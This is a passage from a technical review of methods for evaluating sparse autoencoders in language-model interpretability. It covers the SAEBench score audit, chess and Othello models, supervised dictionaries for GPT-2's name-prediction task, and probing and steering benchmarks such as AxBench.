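The audit generously counts a score as successful if it tracks either the MCC or F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times. Sparse probing's correlation with F1 never exceeded 0.52 on tasks that included common features, and it was −0.22 for single common features with 16 latents. A researcher who cares mainly about correct firing therefore has no well-supported score to use.

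The MCC is also an imperfect standard. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found features whose best-matching latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 but never fired when the feature was present. This happened for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. One cause was that the toy model stored some features in exactly opposite directions. Absolute similarity then matches the same latent to both features, although the latent can fire for only one. Such pairs should be very rare in SynthSAEBench, where the directions are random, but they might be more common in a real network.

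Chanin repeated the test on three versions of the generator with different firing rates or more variable feature strengths, training five SAEs on each. The correlation of SCR top-10 with the MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin argues that sampling noise in the tasks can't explain this range, but each correlation is based on only five SAEs, and the Spearman correlation between random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

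Sparse probing with 16 latents had correlations with the MCC of 0.90 and 1.00 on two of these versions and 0.00 on the one with halved firing rates. Chanin does not count the zero as a failure, because the MCC did not rise steadily with L0 on those data. This defence is unconvincing, since a score that tracks the MCC should also fall when the MCC falls. The zero also raises the possibility that some of the correlation in the main test arose because both the score and the MCC changed with L0. Comparing designs at the same L0 would remove this explanation. The negative control was also unstable, as probing accuracy on the rarer features had correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 with the MCC when features fired more often or had more variable strengths.

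Autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a working language model, so Chanin could not test either against known features. He still recommends reporting both by default because they are repeatable and improve with training. Those properties are weaker evidence of validity than a test against known features would be, and both scores can be high even when a dictionary's directions are mostly random, as the frozen baselines showed. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, recommending that researchers keep SAEBench's individual measurements, with their uncertainty, but not treat its overall ranking as validated.

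Even the sparse probing result comes from a synthetic version of the test. Applying it to language models assumes that real concepts relate to a model's features roughly as the synthetic tasks relate to the generator's features. Chanin acknowledges that a score could pass every check and still be biased on a real model. The validity evidence also depends entirely on a generator he co-designed, so replication on independently designed data would be valuable.

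### Consequences for SAEBench

The audit weakens some of SAEBench's published conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical levels of L0, but two of those five were SCR and TPP. They also reported that SCR and a test for absorption showed especially clear differences between designs. Without SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from sparse probing, RAVEL and the absorption test, which the audit did not examine. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a random language model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on a real one, but they warned against reading much into this because classifiers on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

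In the abstract of the audit, which is listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chanin says that researchers should not use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. The maintainers of SAEBench do not appear to have replied publicly or withdrawn the two scores. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, SAE Bench's description of version 0.6.0 of the software, lists both scores as part of the suite, but that version predates the audit. Version 0.6.0 already includes sae-probes, the version of sparse probing that was most reliable in the audit.

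## Known features in real models and usefulness for a task

Synthetic activations come with a full list of features, but they may not resemble those of a trained network. As a partial substitute, researchers can study a trained network in which they already know some of the features, or measure how well a dictionary performs a particular task without checking whether its features are the true ones.

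### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on labelled activations) can recover the board position from the activations almost perfectly, so the researchers knew many facts that the activations contain, such as "there is a knight on f3". They listed 768 of these for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic facts, such as whether a rook threatens a queen.

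They trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways:

- *Coverage*: for each fact, find the latent whose firing predicts it best, as measured by F1. Coverage is the average of these F1 scores.
- *Board reconstruction*: in 1,000 games, find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact. In another 1,000 games, predict that a fact holds whenever one of its latents fires, and compute the F1 of the predicted board.

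The table gives the best results for facts about pieces and squares.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones, which autointerp failed to do. But some of the coverage can be achieved without any dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* adds a comparison with the Othello model's own neurons, which do quite well.

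Feature splitting could explain why coverage is so much lower than reconstruction. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is 0.40. Together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect for this fact.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also compared SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two widths did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the wider SAEs had better coverage and reconstruction. The researchers concluded that their measures detect improvements that unsupervised scores miss. However, coverage takes the best latent for each fact, so adding latents to a dictionary can never lower it. Coverage is therefore biased towards wider SAEs, much as reconstruction error is, which weakens this evidence. The researchers expected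 the wider SAEs to be better because of their greater capacity, but had no independent evidence for this.

The new measures agreed with the old ones on other points. Both were highest near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where many researchers already looked for the best SAEs.

### Building a dictionary from known attributes

A probe can read a fact from activations even if the model never uses that fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tried to address this problem by first testing their list of features on the model. They chose the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that perform this task and three attributes that they process: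 the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first.

The researchers built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

u(Mary) = average activation over prompts whose answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts.

The prompts combine the attributes independently, so the effects of the other two attributes cancel in the first average. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, the researchers subtract u(Mary) and add u(Mike). They count the edit as accurate if the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the real activation from a prompt about Mike. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), the first version of the paper, such edits led to the same prediction as the real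 activation more than 80% of the time.

The supervised dictionary is then the benchmark for SAEs. An SAE's latents don't have to match the three attributes. For each prompt, an algorithm picks a few latents to remove and a few to add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the real replacement. The main comparison allows two changes, as many as a supervised edit needs.

This freedom means an edit can succeed even when the SAE has not separated the attributes. For example, if an SAE had a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes, swapping one latent would replace the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

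The verdict on SAEs changed between the two versions. In 2024 the SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. Those trained on general text did no better than frozen-decoder SAEs trained on the task. In the 2025 version, two newer designs trained on the task, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. (A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.)

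Better SAE selection contributed to the improvement. In the follow-up post *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), the researchers explained that they had first picked SAEs by L0 and by how well reconstructions preserved the model's answers, and later by how close the SAEs' edits came to the real replacement. For TopK they also set *k* to 3, the known number of attributes. Both choices need knowledge that nobody has for most of what a language model does.

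The post also checks which ordinary scores predicted good edits, using 56 SAE checkpoints at each place in the model. L0 was a better predictor than preservation of the model's answers, and sparser SAEs tended to allow better edits. Part of this link may come from the test itself, because changing two latents out of three moves more of the activation than changing two out of 25.

Because they knew the attributes, Makelov and colleagues also found a failure that would barely affect reconstruction scores. In one component of GPT-2 small, the activations contain both the name to be predicted and the repeated name, and removing either one affects the model's answer about equally. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs learned latents for many of the names to be predicted but for few of the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers artificially shrank the directions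 for the names to be predicted, latents for the repeated names appeared. The SAEs had evidently learned features based on their size in the activations rather than their importance to the answer.

### Finding the components automatically

This method depends on years of research into a single task. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the search for the relevant parts of a model:

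1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in only one attribute.
2. For each connection between components, estimate how much the answer would change if that connection carried the activation from the other prompt. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the answer, so it doesn't require a separate run for each connection.
3. Keep the connections with the largest average effects, and check them by actually disrupting them.
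4. Build the supervised dictionary there.

The method worked on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The second task was induction, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The supervised dictionaries succeeded in more than 80% of edits on all three models and consistently beat public SAEs. On Gemma, with two changes, an SAE with 65,000 latents made the right edit in about 25% of cases, and one with 16,000 did so in about 5%. With 16 changes, the success rate rose to between 40% and 50%.

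Some of the SAEs' deficit may come from the procedure. The public SAEs describe the combined output of many components, while the edits take place in individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. Venhoff and colleagues therefore approximated each head's output by fitting a selection of the SAE's directions to it. This avoided training a new SAE for every head, but it used the SAEs for a purpose they weren't trained for.

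### Are the listed features the model's own?

All these tests penalise a dictionary for differing from the researchers' list, which is fair only if the list matches the model. In the chess study, for example, latents usually tracked pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned", not by colour. The researchers avoided a mismatch by using only activations from just before White's moves, when "my king" and "the white king" are the same piece. If they had used every move but still listed facts by colour, and both colours occupied a given square equally often, a latent that perfectly detected the mover's own knight there would have been right about "white knight" only half the time. Its F1 would have dropped from 1 to 0.50, although it matched the model's own representation.

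A list of known features can also omit some that the model has learned. A latent that fires whenever a rook threatens a queen, anywhere on the board, is a poor detector of any single piece on any single square. It gets credit only because the list of strategic facts includes rook threats. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the researchers' preconceptions.

The name-prediction study has better evidence for its list, because edits based on the three attributes change the model's behaviour as predicted. Makelov and colleagues also tried a richer list, with separate directions for each name in the first and second positions. The new directions behaved like sums of the old ones, which suggests that the model does represent name and position separately. But a successful edit shows only that the attributes are compatible with the model's computation, and other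 descriptions might be compatible too. In the follow-up post, gated SAEs edited better than ordinary ones even though their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions, so the researchers suspect that the supervised dictionary misses some structure.

Researchers can remove most of this doubt by building the computation into the model. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, so the experimenter decides which components compute what. The paper uses them to compare methods that search for circuits. One popular method, ACDC, clearly beat an older one but did not differ significantly from a gradient-based one. The paper does not rank dictionaries, though a similar test could check whether a latent corresponds to a variable in the built-in circuit. Such a test would be limited because each model has only one circuit, so its activations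 probably contain far fewer competing features than a language model's.

### Do SAEs make better probes?

Usefulness can be measured without a list of features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with a practical task where success is hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and checking whether one sentence implies another.

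For each task, they applied sparse probing to activations from Gemma-2-9B, using 16 or 128 latents. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

With enough SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baselines on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and then tested it on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

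The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a ready-made set of concepts might compensate for poor data. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled up to half the examples. None of these changes gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

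These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs for ordinary classification, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can make information easier to use but cannot give a probe any information that the raw activation lacks. Even the true dictionary might not help to recognise front-page headlines, because a language model is unlikely to have a single feature dedicated to them.

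### Do SAEs steer better?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. The tests used two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents. The competing methods learned from 144 generated texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

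For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
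| LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Using labelled texts to choose the latent closed 90% of the gap in detection between SAEs and the best method. Most of the gap therefore came from the descriptions rather than a lack of suitable latents. But simple word counts did almost as well, so the detection test does not require much understanding of the concept. The latents chosen with labelled texts did not improve steering.

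In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the steering result. They labelled latents by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents that an earlier test predicted would steer poorly, kept the 50 best matches among the rest, and tuned the edit strength for each. With these latents, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still less well than prompting.

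The two experiments test different things. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and needed a latent for it, as someone with a particular goal would. Jørgensen and Hansen started with latents that already matched a concept well, which excluded concepts without a good latent. Their result shows that some latents are good for steering and that poor labels had hidden this, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user might want.

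### Rankings from one task to another

In *AxBench*, linear probes easily beat SAE latents at detection but lost to them at steering, so performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another. The best L0 also depends on the task. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while in the name-prediction study a lower L0 went with better edits. Jørgensen and Hansen found that both sparse and dense SAEs could steer, contrary to earlier work favouring sparse ones. These studies used different models and SAEs, so L0 may not be the only cause of the differences, but a researcher could not have used the results for one task to choose an L0 for another.

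The coloured shapes from the start of this report show why such reversals can happen even with perfect measurements. Suppose the four kinds of object are equally common and a classifier may use only one latent. The dictionary of separate colours and shapes gives 100% accuracy for detecting red objects, and the dictionary of whole objects gives 75%. For detecting red squares, the figures are reversed, even though the generating directions are the same.

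A task result can therefore settle which dictionary to use for that task, if the test follows the procedure the user will follow. The best choice depends on the purpose, as von Luxburg and colleagues described for clustering. A task result is poor evidence about which dictionary is true, since a method can do well without identifying any features, as prompting did when it performed best in the steering comparison.

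Some tasks are still more informative about the model than others. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect, as in the name-prediction edits.

Most of these comparisons also favour supervised methods by supplying labelled examples of a known concept. SAEs may be more distinctively useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one version of this by using latents to look for mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in their data sets. The latents initially looked promising, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The researchers say SAEs may still be useful elsewhere, and they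 cite a few earlier successes. In one of these, removing latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce.
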